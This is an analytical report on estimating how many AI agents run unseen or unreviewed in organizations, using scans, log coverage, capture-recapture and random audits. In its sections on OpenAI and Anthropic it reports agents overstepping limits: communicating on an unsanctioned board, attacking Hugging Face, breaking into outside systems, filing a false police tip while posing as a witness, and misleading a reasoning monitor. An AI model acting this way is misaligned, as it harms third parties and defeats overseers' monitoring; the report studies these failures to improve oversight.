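An agent can also become harder to recognize while it is running. For some AI services, the detector relied on Windows' temporary record of which service an address belonged to. In one experiment, 12 agents each kept a connection open for six minutes. After 295 seconds, the detector could no longer identify the service behind any connection, although all 12 were still open. If a scan misses such an agent an hour into its work, another scan an hour later will probably miss it too.

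False alarms also accumulate over repeated scans. If each scan has an independent 2% chance of flagging a laptop that has no agent, about 18% of such laptops would be flagged at least once in ten scans. A company that counts every laptop flagged during a week therefore needs detection and false-alarm rates for the whole week rather than for a single scan.

### Installed, active and unapproved

On Canale and Soulis's own workstation, the detector found traces of eight AI tools. Three were running, one had run in the past month, and one was installed but showed no evidence of recent use. The other three had been uninstalled, leaving only folders. The count for this computer could therefore be eight if it includes every trace, five if it includes only installed tools, or three if it includes only running ones.

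Even a count of running agents can overstate use. When the researchers scanned with administrator rights, they found two more active items, which were background services for Claude Desktop and the Codex application. Windows runs these services whether or not anyone uses the applications.

The same distinctions matter for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It can read email and files, run commands and take instructions through messaging apps. Okta describes checks for whether an AI assistant has been downloaded, has been installed or is actively listening on a device. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes finding it by looking for network requests to OpenClaw's web address or by listing OpenClaw packages on company computers. The requests could come from someone who only read the website,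 and the package list includes copies that were installed but never used.

These checks can't show whether the employer approved the agent unless their results are compared with a list of approved tools. Any errors or omissions in that list make the comparison less accurate.

### Counts from real machines

Much of the published data concerns MCP servers, which are easier to find than agents because many AI tools list them in a settings file. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. It also reports that 43% ran two or more AI coding tools and 37% ran three or more.

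The last two figures leave only 6% of developers with exactly two tools, which is surprisingly few. Snyk's scan may have counted some leftover folders as tools, or one product as several. The sample also included early adopters of Snyk's product for securing AI coding, who may use more AI tools than other developers.

Snyk doesn't report how many of the tools or servers employers had approved. Canale and Soulis say the study found MCP servers outside companies' central inventories, but Snyk wrote only that servers "may be" installed outside them.

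Among all employees, the share is probably much lower. *MCP Servers Under the Microscope* (nhi-mgmt-group) summarizes research by the vendor Clutch Security in which about 15% of employees ran MCP servers. The two results are compatible. For example, if 30% of employees were developers, half of them had a server and nobody else did, the overall share would be 15%. The summary classes 38% of the servers as unofficial and unverified, but this doesn't show how many were unapproved, because an employer may allow an unofficial server or forbid an official one.

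Pluto Security, which sells software for finding AI tools, reports that the median organization in its data had 288 different MCP servers on its computers. Among computers with at least one, 43% used only remote servers, which run on someone else's machine. A scan that looks only for locally running MCP servers would miss these computers. At four of Pluto's customers, the number of different servers grew by 72% to 98% between May and August 2026, so a complete list from May would have covered at most 58% of the servers in August.

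The count of 288 MCP servers doesn't measure how many agents a company has or how active they are. One agent may use ten servers, and a server may stay in a settings file for months without any agent using it.

Counts of agents themselves more often measure how many organizations use them than how many computers run them. Canzanese reports in *Beyond Shadow AI* that 75% of Netskope's customer organizations had adopted Claude Code and 58% had adopted Codex. These percentages don't show how many people or computers run the tools, and many of the organizations will have approved their use.

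The most widely repeated figure for OpenClaw has the same limitation. Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, reports that 22% of Token Security's customers had employees actively using OpenClaw, though the post's title says that one in five "have it installed". Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, dates the finding to January 2026, when the agent was new.

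Within days, Business of Tech (2026) reported that about 22% of employees at the customer companies used OpenClaw. That is very different from 22% of the companies having at least one user. If every customer had 1,000 employees and each affected company had three OpenClaw users, fewer than 0.1% of employees would be users. Some of the use may not have been on work computers, since Balilti describes employees connecting company accounts to an agent on a personal laptop.

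Bitdefender reports OpenClaw on company machines but gives the number only as "hundreds" of agents. That could be a large or a tiny share, depending on how many computers Bitdefender monitors.

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike keynote about a Fortune 500 customer that turned on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its computers, although it had approved only 300. CrowdStrike used the case to introduce a new product, so it is probably an extreme example among its customers.

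Subtracting 300 from 18,000 gives 17,700 unapproved agents only if both numbers are in the same unit. A company that approves Claude Code for 5,000 developers has approved one product, but counting by user and device would give 5,000 agents. If the 300 were products or projects rather than individual copies, many of the 18,000 could be approved. To check, the company would have to group the 18,000 by product and owner, match each group to its approvals, and set aside background services that nobody had used.

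## Approved agents whose actions nobody reviews

An organization can approve an agent without deciding who will review its actions. The agent can appear in every inventory and still work for months without anyone except its user looking at what it does. Better searches of laptops and networks won't help with such agents, because the organization already knows about them.

### From approval to an unread log

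An organization may approve an agent to reconcile invoices every night but keep no log of its actions, perhaps because the product offers little or no usage monitoring, as with 12 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. Or it may delete the logs after 30 days to save storage, although an accounting error might not surface until the end of the quarter.

An organization that keeps the logs may read them only after something goes wrong. Even then, they may not show who was responsible. If the agent signs in through an account that several people share, the log records the action but not who took it. If it uses the bookkeeper's account, the log shows the bookkeeper's name whether the bookkeeper or the agent changed a supplier's bank details.

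It can also be hard to tell which actions belong to the same job. Anthropic cannot reliably group the requests that customers' agents send to its models into sessions, so it analyzes each tool call in isolation. A reviewer with records like these might see that an agent opened a confidential file and that an agent sent an email, but be unable to tell whether the two actions were related.

The volume of agent activity also makes full review hard. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each call can check 960 in eight hours, so checking every call from that one agent would take nine reviewers.

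When a supplier adds an agent to software that the organization already uses, the supplier decides what the agent's log contains and how long it is kept. The organization approved the software before the agent existed, so probably nobody has the job of reading that log.

An agent can also keep running after its owner leaves the company. If it runs on a schedule under an account that belongs to a program rather than a person, closing the owner's account doesn't stop it. Its error messages go to a mailbox nobody opens, and the remaining staff may not know which of its actions are normal. A company can count such agents by comparing the owners named in its agent inventory with the current staff list.

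Surveys are little help in judging how common these failures are. Gravitee's 47% figure covers both monitoring and security, and an executive may know that logging is switched on without knowing whether anyone reads the logs. It would be more useful to ask the administrators of agent software how many agent actions someone examined last month, and how many agents have an owner who still works at the organization.

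### How closely users supervise their agents

Users who check their agents' actions limit the damage from actions the organization doesn't review, though this isn't organizational oversight. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions. The share of actions approved automatically is probably higher, because people have the most reason to turn off approval requests when a job has many steps. If auto-approved sessions contain three times as many actions on average as other sessions, 40% of sessions would account for 67% of actions.

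Users who do receive approval requests accept 93% of them, according to an Anthropic engineering post about a feature that replaces most such requests. Anthropic presents this as a symptom of fatigue, which is plausible, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether users pay attention. If a careful person would refuse 7 of every 100 requests, a user who reads them all and refuses those 7 has the same acceptance rate as one who refuses 7 at random. To tell the two apart, a company could insert a few harmless but obviously wrong requests and count how many of them users refuse.

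Interruptions are also an ambiguous sign of supervision, because users interrupt Claude Code mostly for reasons other than preventing harm. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the two most common reasons were that Claude needed missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but preventing harm isn't a separate category among the common reasons. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may therefore mean that the agent needed less help.

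Supervision is weakest on complicated jobs. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, leaving 13% and 33% with apparently nobody involved. Like the overall figure of 73%, these estimates of human involvement are probably too high, although Anthropic couldn't see any later review in customers' own systems.

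The study's figure of 80% is the share of calls from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. It doesn't measure human oversight, because a safeguard could be a restriction on what the agent may access, with no human involved.

### OpenAI's isolated agents and their message board

Companies that develop AI know more about agents than almost any of their customers, but they also miss what their own agents do. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started a series of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and investigated the case with Redwood, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, the site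 for sharing models.

OpenAI had launched all of these agents, so none was a shadow agent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the break-in lasted five days and that OpenAI disclosed it in late July. The newspaper's account at that point refers to a single "agent". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the much larger numbers followed at the end of August, after an outside team had spent six days reconstructing events.

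It is hard to put one number on the delay. CPO Magazine dates the activity under investigation from June 26 to July 13, so it began nearly two weeks before the tests that Redwood describes. OpenAI announced the break-in three to four weeks after June 26, or about two weeks after July 8. Both figures overstate how long OpenAI took to discover the break-in, since it must have noticed it before announcing it. It took longer than either figure for anyone outside OpenAI to learn how many agents had taken part.

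Even someone who knew where to look would have needed about 29 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files at one minute each. OpenAI shared more than a thousand full transcripts with the investigators and gave them unusually high usage limits to analyze the data quickly. METR still noted gaps in the data in an earlier report, and OpenAI sent a more complete set in mid-August.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

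Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some that belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

The model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when, on July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, posing as a possible witness. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Discovery took 72 days, and notification took another 9. The police complained of a "two-month delay", though the total of 81 days is closer to three months.

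The police also had a record of the tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), after Anthropic told them about it, they found it in the website's files, marked as spam and never forwarded. Marking it as spam kept a false lead from detectives but didn't alert anyone that an AI agent was submitting forms.

Checking the action against the agent's instructions might not have helped either. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

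In Anthropic's more serious incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that an error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had therefore failed to detect for between six and eight months.

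Fortune (2026) reports that the organizations affected by the first three incidents had not detected the intrusions either before Anthropic contacted them. According to Anthropic, Claude did not try to conceal evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents, so anyone who reviewed the right transcripts could have found it.

These cases show that a serious action can go unnoticed for months even with approval, detailed records and expert staff in place. They don't show how often ordinary companies miss harmful actions, because the most serious cases came from tests in which the agents had instructions to attack computer systems. Few office agents have such instructions. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically.

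### Measuring the unreviewed share

A company can start by calculating its review coverage, which is the number of agent actions it examined divided by the number it recorded. If its agents logged 50,000 actions last month and people or automated monitors examined 6,000 of them, review coverage was 12%.

An action should count as examined only if a reviewer or monitor reached a decision about it, such as "fine" or "needs follow-up". Opening a log file with 5,000 lines doesn't count as examining 5,000 actions, and if three people review the same action, it should be counted once.

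Agents that are in the inventory but keep no log also belong in the calculation. If the company estimates from suppliers' bills that these agents took another 10,000 actions, coverage falls to 6,000 out of 60,000, or 10%, and 54,000 actions are unreviewed. To get the unreviewed share, the company divides the 54,000 by all agent actions, including hidden ones. If 20% of all actions are hidden, the total is 75,000, of which 72% are unreviewed actions by approved agents and 8% are reviewed.

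The company can review a random sample of the 44,000 logged actions that nobody has examined to estimate how many were harmful, which these numbers don't measure. Suppose reviewers read 300 and find 3 that someone should have stopped. That is 1%, or about 440 of the 44,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 90 to 1,270. If they find none, that is good evidence that harmful actions are uncommon, but the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

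The sample has to be random. Reviewers who choose the actions that look interesting will find more problems per hour, but they can't use the result to estimate how many problems are in the actions they didn't read. Reviewers should also see the steps around each sampled action, since an email may look harmless until they know which file the agent opened just before sending it.

Besides reading a random sample, a company can read every action it can't undo. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample, the 44,000 unread actions would include about 350 of these, few enough for one person to read in a day.

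### Why alerts don't measure coverage

Security teams often report how many alerts their monitoring produced. That number depends on how much the monitor examined, how readily it raises an alert and how many problems there were, so it can't stand in for coverage. Two invented companies with the same number of alerts illustrate this:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
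| Actions the monitor examined | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of examined actions it flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Coverage | 100% | 10% |

A fall in alerts is just as ambiguous, because agents may be behaving better or the monitor may have stopped receiving logs from a busy department.

Coverage also depends on what the monitor looks for. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Anthropic published this result on September 9 and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. The search was for incidents as serious as a break-in, and a false entry on a public form is much less serious. Citing the 481 million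 transcripts would therefore mislead someone who asked whether Claude had done anything wrong on a government website.

### Counting automated review only as far as its misses are known

Nobody can read everything, so most review will have to be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. An action that such a monitor examines no longer counts as unreviewed, so a company could quickly reduce the unreviewed share to zero by running a very bad monitor over all its logs.

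It should therefore also report effective coverage, meaning the share of harmful actions that would come to somebody's attention:

effective coverage = share that people read + (share that only the monitor reads × detection rate × share of alerts that someone opens)

Suppose people read 2% of actions and notice every harmful one. The monitor reads the other 98% and detects 60% of the harmful ones, but staff open only half of its alerts. Effective coverage is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 31%, even though the unreviewed share is zero because either a person or the monitor reads every action. If the monitor blocks harmful actions by itself, the last factor is 1 instead of 0.5.

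The detection rate is the hardest part to estimate. One way is to replay known incidents, as Anthropic did. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides in the user's place whether an action may run, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Three cases are far too few to establish a rate, since two out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The programmer Simon Willison, who prefers auto mode to constant approval requests, points out a different result, a miss rate of 11%. The two results needn't conflict, because a detection rate applies only to the kind of cases tested.

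Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. An average detection rate can therefore overstate protection against the worst cases, because the faulty reasoning that leads an agent to do harm can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

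A company can look for such misses by having people read a random sample of the actions the monitor cleared, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. It can also plant harmless test actions to see whether the monitor flags them, as it would to check a laptop scanner.

### Recording the delay between event and discovery

For every harmful action it finds, a company should record when the action happened, when someone noticed it and when the people affected heard about it. The last two need separate dates because they can be days apart. In the police case, Anthropic knew about the tip nine days before the police did.

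A simple average of these delays will usually be too low because it leaves out everything the company hasn't found yet. The error is largest for recent months. If an action from three weeks ago has already been found, its delay can be at most three weeks, so a company that looks only at the past month will always seem to discover problems quickly.

A better method is to group harmful actions by the month they happened and track how many have been found after 30, 60 and 180 days. Suppose that half of the harmful actions eventually found from earlier months were found within 60 days. If the company has found three from a month that ended 60 days ago, it should expect to find about six in total. Six is a minimum, because the calculation leaves out actions that nobody will ever discover.

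Coverage also affects the delay. If reviewers examine a random 5% of an agent's runs, an error repeated once a week will go unnoticed for 20 weeks on average. An error that happens only once has a 95% chance of not appearing in the sample.

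## Estimating the agents that appear in no record

The last calculation of the unreviewed share assumed that 20% of all agent actions were hidden. An organization can't read that figure from its logs, but it can estimate it in four ways, listed here from cheapest to most expensive: comparing totals, matching overlapping lists, planting test agents and auditing random computers. No published study appears to apply any of them to all the agents in an organization, so the company figures below are invented.

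### Comparing totals

When a program uses an AI model, the provider usually charges by the amount of text the model processes. A company's bills therefore include the work of agents that nobody has listed, as long as the company pays for it. Suppose the bills for one month come to $40,000 and the logs of known agents account for $31,000. That leaves $9,000, or 22.5% of the spending, unexplained. An accountant and an engineer could make this comparison in a day or two.

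The $9,000 may include ordinary software, such as a transcription script. If it all came from hidden agents whose models cost half as much per action, those agents took about 37% of the actions rather than 22.5%. Small errors in the logs also matter, because if the $31,000 is off by up to 10%, the remainder could be anything from $5,900 to $12,100.

The method assumes that the total is complete, but the total leaves out free accounts and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. A flat monthly fee also doesn't show how much anyone used the product. If the remainder is negative, the method has clearly failed, because the logs account for more than the company paid.

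Some organizations don't know the total either. *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken* (Reijner, 2026) reports that a Dutch parliamentary debate in September was mainly about how the government can know which digital suppliers it depends on if it doesn't know which ones it pays.

Only the AI providers have a total for agent activity on personal accounts. A provider could have a model label each tool call on those accounts as work or private and publish the results by industry. Even a fairly accurate model could overcount work calls. Suppose it labels 12 million of 100 million calls as work. If it catches all the real work but also mislabels 5% of private calls, only about 7.4 million were work. Some of those 7.4 million would come from freelancers, who have no employer to oversee them, and others would already be in an employer's network log.

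### Matching overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of a later catch is marked. This method, capture–recapture, also works with two incomplete lists of the same population. Suppose a company's expense claims reveal 120 unapproved agents, a one-time scan of its computers reveals 200, and 60 agents are on both lists. The scan found half of the agents in the expense claims. If it also found half of all unapproved agents, there are 400:

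total = agents on list A × agents on list B / agents on both = 120 × 200 / 60 = 400

The two lists contain 260 different agents, so 140 of the 400 are on neither. The scan alone found another 140, which also count as hidden because the scan was a special search. Only the 120 agents in the expense claims are in records the company ordinarily keeps, so 280 of the 400 are hidden.

The simple formula becomes unreliable when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one at the end, which gives 121 × 201 / 61 − 1, or about 398. The correction makes little difference here, but if a small company had lists of 12 and 20 agents with one match, the simple formula would give 240 and Chapman's about 136. The 95% interval around 398 runs from about 340 to 460 and accounts only for chance error.

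*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) gives the method's assumptions. The population must not change between the lists, members must be matched across the lists without error, and neither list may contain false entries. On at least one list, every member must have the same chance of appearing, which makes the lists independent.

Matching is hard in practice because an expense claim might read "Anthropic, $20" next to an employee's name, while the scan gives a program and a laptop number. If staff overlook 12 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises to 500. False entries also raise it. If 40 of the scan's 200 finds are false alarms and none of them matches a claim, the correct estimate is 320, so it is worth checking the finds by hand first. Expense claims from the spring will include agents that people had abandoned by the time of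 an autumn scan, which raises the estimate just as missed matches do.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The independence assumption is the weakest. A developer who buys a commercial agent may well claim the cost and install it on a work laptop, so the agent has a good chance of being on both lists. A home-made script that uses a free account is unlikely to be on either. The table splits the same 120, 200 and 60 agents into these two kinds.

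| Kind of agent | Expense claims | Scan | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 60 | 80 | 48 | 100 |
| Home-made | 60 | 120 | 12 | 600 |
| All, without splitting | 120 | 200 | 60 | 400 |

Estimating commercial and home-made agents separately gives 700 agents. The unsplit estimate is too low because most of the matches are commercial agents, which are easy to find and make the scan look more thorough than it is. Splitting makes the estimate less precise. With only 12 matches, the 95% interval for home-made agents runs from roughly 320 to 820.

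If the company splits its agents into groups, the lists need to be independent only within each group, which *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes as an important relaxation of the usual assumption. Splitting helps only if the company knows which differences between agents affect their chances of appearing on each list.

Researchers in other fields often find that members likely to appear on one list are also likely to appear on another. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports this for health and population data, and *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) for human rights data. The opposite is also possible. If the employees who claim expenses mostly run their agents on rented servers, the scan will miss those agents more often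 than others, and the estimate will be too high. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) states that ignoring unequal chances of capture can bias an estimate in arbitrary ways.

One list can also affect the other, as when a security team uses expense claims to decide which laptops to scan. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes this problem from dependence caused by people's behavior.

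Two lists alone can't show how dependent they are, so a company should calculate the total under several assumptions. Let ψ be the odds ratio, meaning how many times higher the odds of being found by the scan are for an agent in the expense claims than for one that isn't. In the example, the number of agents on neither list is 140 × ψ:

| ψ | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 330 |
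| 1 (independent) | 140 | 400 |
| 2 | 280 | 540 |
| 3 | 420 | 680 |

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* includes a similar check on real data. Slight positive dependence made little difference, but with strong dependence the new ranges barely overlapped the old ones.

### What a third list adds

Suppose the company also audits its account grants, the permissions that employees give to outside tools, and finds 100 unapproved agents. It can then count how many of these 100 appear on neither of the other two lists.

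| | With a grant | Without a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expense claims and scan | 24 | 36 |
| Expense claims only | 16 | 44 |
| Scan only | 20 | 120 |
| Neither | 40 | unknown |

Among agents with a grant, the odds of being found by the scan are 24 to 16 for those in the expense claims and 20 to 40 for the others, so the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. If the ratio is also 3 among agents without a grant, the number of agents on none of the lists is 3 × 44 × 120 / 36 = 440. Adding the 300 agents on at least one list gives an estimated total of 740, compared with 400 when only the first two lists are used.

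This is a simple log-linear model, a type that *drpop* (2021) describes as very common in capture–recapture. It assumes that the dependence between the lists is the same with and without a grant. That is usually more plausible than assuming the lists are independent, but the company can't test it either, because the test would require the number it is trying to estimate.

A third list makes some failures visible. The expense claims and the grants have 40 agents in common, so those two lists give an estimate of 120 × 100 / 40 = 300 agents. The company has already found 300, and the estimate would mean that three imperfect lists had missed none, so the expense claims and the grants are almost certainly dependent.

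Some agents cannot appear on any of the lists. An agent that runs on a private laptop, uses a free account and never connects to a company account leaves no claim, no grant and nothing for the scan to find. The 740 does not include such agents, however carefully the company models the lists.

### Planting test agents

A company can measure how much a scan misses by planting test agents and counting how many the scan finds. Suppose it installs 30 harmless agents, with permission from management and from the people whose computers it uses. Each agent has an end date and a fixed task, such as creating and editing files in an empty folder. Someone outside the security team keeps the list of planted agents. If the next scan finds 18 of them, its detection rate is about 60%. If the scan also finds 200 real agents, after staff remove false alarms, the total number of real agents is about 200 / 0.6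 = 333.

Building and placing the 30 agents might take two people a couple of weeks. With so few planted agents, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 41% to 77%, so the total could be from about 260 to 490. With 120 planted agents and 72 found, the range for the total narrows to about 290 to 390.

New York City plants people as decoys in the same way to test its annual count of people sleeping on the streets. In 2006 the counters found 85% of the decoys, up from 70% a year earlier, and the city adjusted its estimate for the ones they missed. According to NYU Journalism, such an adjustment raised one count from 3,594 to 4,395.

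The change from 70% to 85% is a good reason to repeat the test with every scan. If a scan finds 200 agents, the estimated total is 286 at the lower rate and 235 at the higher one. A company that kept using last year's rate after improving its scanner would overestimate its number of agents by about a fifth.

Decoys measure only what a count misses in the places it covers. In *Estimating numbers of unsheltered homeless people through plant-capture and postcount survey methods*, Hopper, Shinn and colleagues (2008) therefore combined New York's decoys with a later survey, in which interviewers asked people at soup kitchens and other services for the homeless where they had been on the night of the count. A company could likewise ask employees anonymously where their agents ran. If a quarter of the agents ran on machines the scan doesn't cover, the estimate would rise from 333 to 444.

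The main weakness is that planted agents may not resemble real ones. Security staff tend to build the kinds of agents they already know how to find, and they may leave them running all day, whereas many real agents run intermittently and are therefore harder to find. Developers outside the security team should therefore build some of the planted agents, preferably as copies of real agents that were found by accident.

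The company can also compare the planted agents with real ones that employees disclose. If the scan finds 60% of the planted agents but only 9 of 30 disclosed ones (30%), the planted agents were probably too easy to find. At a detection rate of 30%, the 200 agents the scan found imply a total of about 667.

### Auditing random computers

The most labor-intensive method is also the most reliable for the computers it covers. An auditor chooses 300 computers at random from a complete list and checks each one's installed programs, scripts, scheduled jobs and settings files. If 45 of them hold an unlisted agent, the estimated share is 15%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. In a company with 4,000 computers, that is about 600 computers, and probably between 440 and 760. At two hours per computer, the audit takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person.

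Tax authorities use random audits to estimate undeclared income. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks most returns for audit because they look suspicious, but it also audits a random sample for research. Although the suspicious returns yield more undeclared income per audit, the IRS uses the random sample to estimate how much income taxpayers in general leave undeclared. Auditors miss some income, so IRS analysts raise the estimate, partly by comparing auditors who find a lot with auditors who find little.

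A company can make the same allowance by having a second examiner recheck some of the computers that seemed clean. Suppose the second examiner rechecks 60 of the 255 and finds an agent on 3, or 5%. At that rate, about 13 of the 255 have agents, which raises the overall share from 15% to 19%. If the second examiner finds many more, the first examination wasn't thorough enough to be useful.

Refusals are a bigger threat to the estimate. Suppose 60 of the 300 employees decline and the auditor finds agents on 36 of the other 240 computers. The share among the computers examined is still 15%, but the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 12%, if none of those who declined has an agent, to 32%, if all of them do. Warning people weeks ahead also gives them time to delete agents. If the share falls steadily from the first computers examined to the last, some people probably did so.

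Examining a larger share of developers' computers than of others makes sense, provided the company weights the results by group size. Suppose 800 of the 4,000 computers belong to developers, and the auditor examines 150 of these and 150 others. If 45 of the developers' computers and 6 of the others hold an agent, the estimate is 30% of 800 plus 4% of 3,200, or 368 computers, about 9% of the total. Without weighting, the estimate would be 51 out of 300, or 17%.

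An audit can also count actions if the agents keep a local history. Say the hidden agents on the 300 computers took 9,000 actions last week and the recorded agents took 27,000. The hidden share of actions is 25%. If agents on one computer took 6,000 of the hidden actions, the share without that computer would be 10%, so the company should report both figures.

Even a perfect audit of work computers misses agents on personal laptops and rented servers, and agents inside suppliers' products.

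### Consent and privacy

A thorough examination can expose private messages, medical letters or job applications. The examiner needs to know only which agents are present, whether they are on record and how many actions they took, so the company can forbid the examiner to copy prompts and file contents. An outside firm could do the examination and report totals without names.

For personal devices, the company should ask permission and not penalize anyone who refuses. Even then, employees may feel unable to say no, and European data protection authorities doubt that consent at work is usually freely given. Alternatively, the company could ask employees to run a small program themselves, look at its output and decide whether to send it.

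The company also has to decide before the audit what will happen to people found with an unapproved agent. If the audit leads to punishment, the next one will find fewer agents because employees will have hidden them better. A promise not to discipline anyone for what the audit finds protects employees and helps keep the estimate from being too low. The promise needs a stated exception for serious dangers that the examiner can't ignore, such as an agent sending customer records to strangers.

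### Government registers and independent counts

Several governments publish lists of the AI they use, and auditors have checked some of these lists. The audits help show how complete such lists are, but the lists can't be used to count agents because they cover all kinds of AI, and one entry may involve many agents or none.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 70 government organizations named 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the national Algorithm Register. That percentage exaggerates the gap because, according to the full Dutch report (*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*), 141 of the systems had ended, 167 were experiments and 120 were in use, and not every system had to be registered. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18% of the systems in use.

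The count of 433 systems is also likely to be too low. The organizations reported their own systems, and the auditors did not check whether the answers were complete. The auditors also excluded systems for military or national security purposes and AI that civil servants used on their own initiative, which would include shadow AI. *CTIVD* (Nieuws.nl, September 2026) reported that a Dutch oversight committee found that the two intelligence services lack sufficient insight into their own use of AI.

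The auditors could have estimated the undercount by checking how many of the AI systems in the register also appeared in the survey. Suppose the register had contained 30 systems from these organizations, and the organizations had named 22 of them in the survey. The survey would have caught 73% of those systems, and the estimated total would be 433 × 30 / 22, or about 590. Even this estimate could be too low, because the same officials may have supplied both lists.

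A dedicated search at one Dutch agency found many algorithms missing from the register. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had published 4 algorithms there when it set up a task force, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The task force identified 38, so the register had covered about a tenth of them. The agency then published 9 of the 38, which brought its total to 13.

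The register as a whole grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The ministry asked government auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the auditors examined 37 entries from ten organizations and found that two thirds had nothing in the field for impact assessments. A sample of entries can't show how many algorithms are missing from the register, but the auditors also learned that five of the ten organizations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought.

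Auditors can know about a system that is missing from a public register. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Dutch benefits agency still uses an unregistered algorithm to find parents who may have to repay childcare benefits. The Court of Audit criticized that algorithm in May 2025.

Britain has no official total of the AI tools its government uses. The minister Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* page gives 125 published records and notes that the government met its target of publishing a record for every tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. The target did not cover tools they hadn't identified. Departments must commit to publishing a record before they receive money for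 a tool that falls under the standard, but free tools and features that suppliers switch on may need no new funding and so escape this check.

The latest US inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, 1,818 were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Both sources report growth of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140, so the choice of baseline accounts for a large part of the reported growth.

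Some of the growth also comes from better reporting. MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024 and then listed seven uses. According to ExecutiveGov, a senator asked in 2024 why the agency had left out fraud detection, which it had publicly acknowledged using AI for. Such public statements can serve as a second list.

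The most detailed check concerns the IRS. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026) counted 126 active AI uses in the agency's internal inventory in June 2025. Of these, 65 were exempt from public reporting, so an outsider could have seen at most 61. The inventory also left out contracted tools that help build criminal cases, and the officials responsible planned to add seven uses. Earlier, it had left out AI used by a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, because IRS officials didn't know the contractor was using it.

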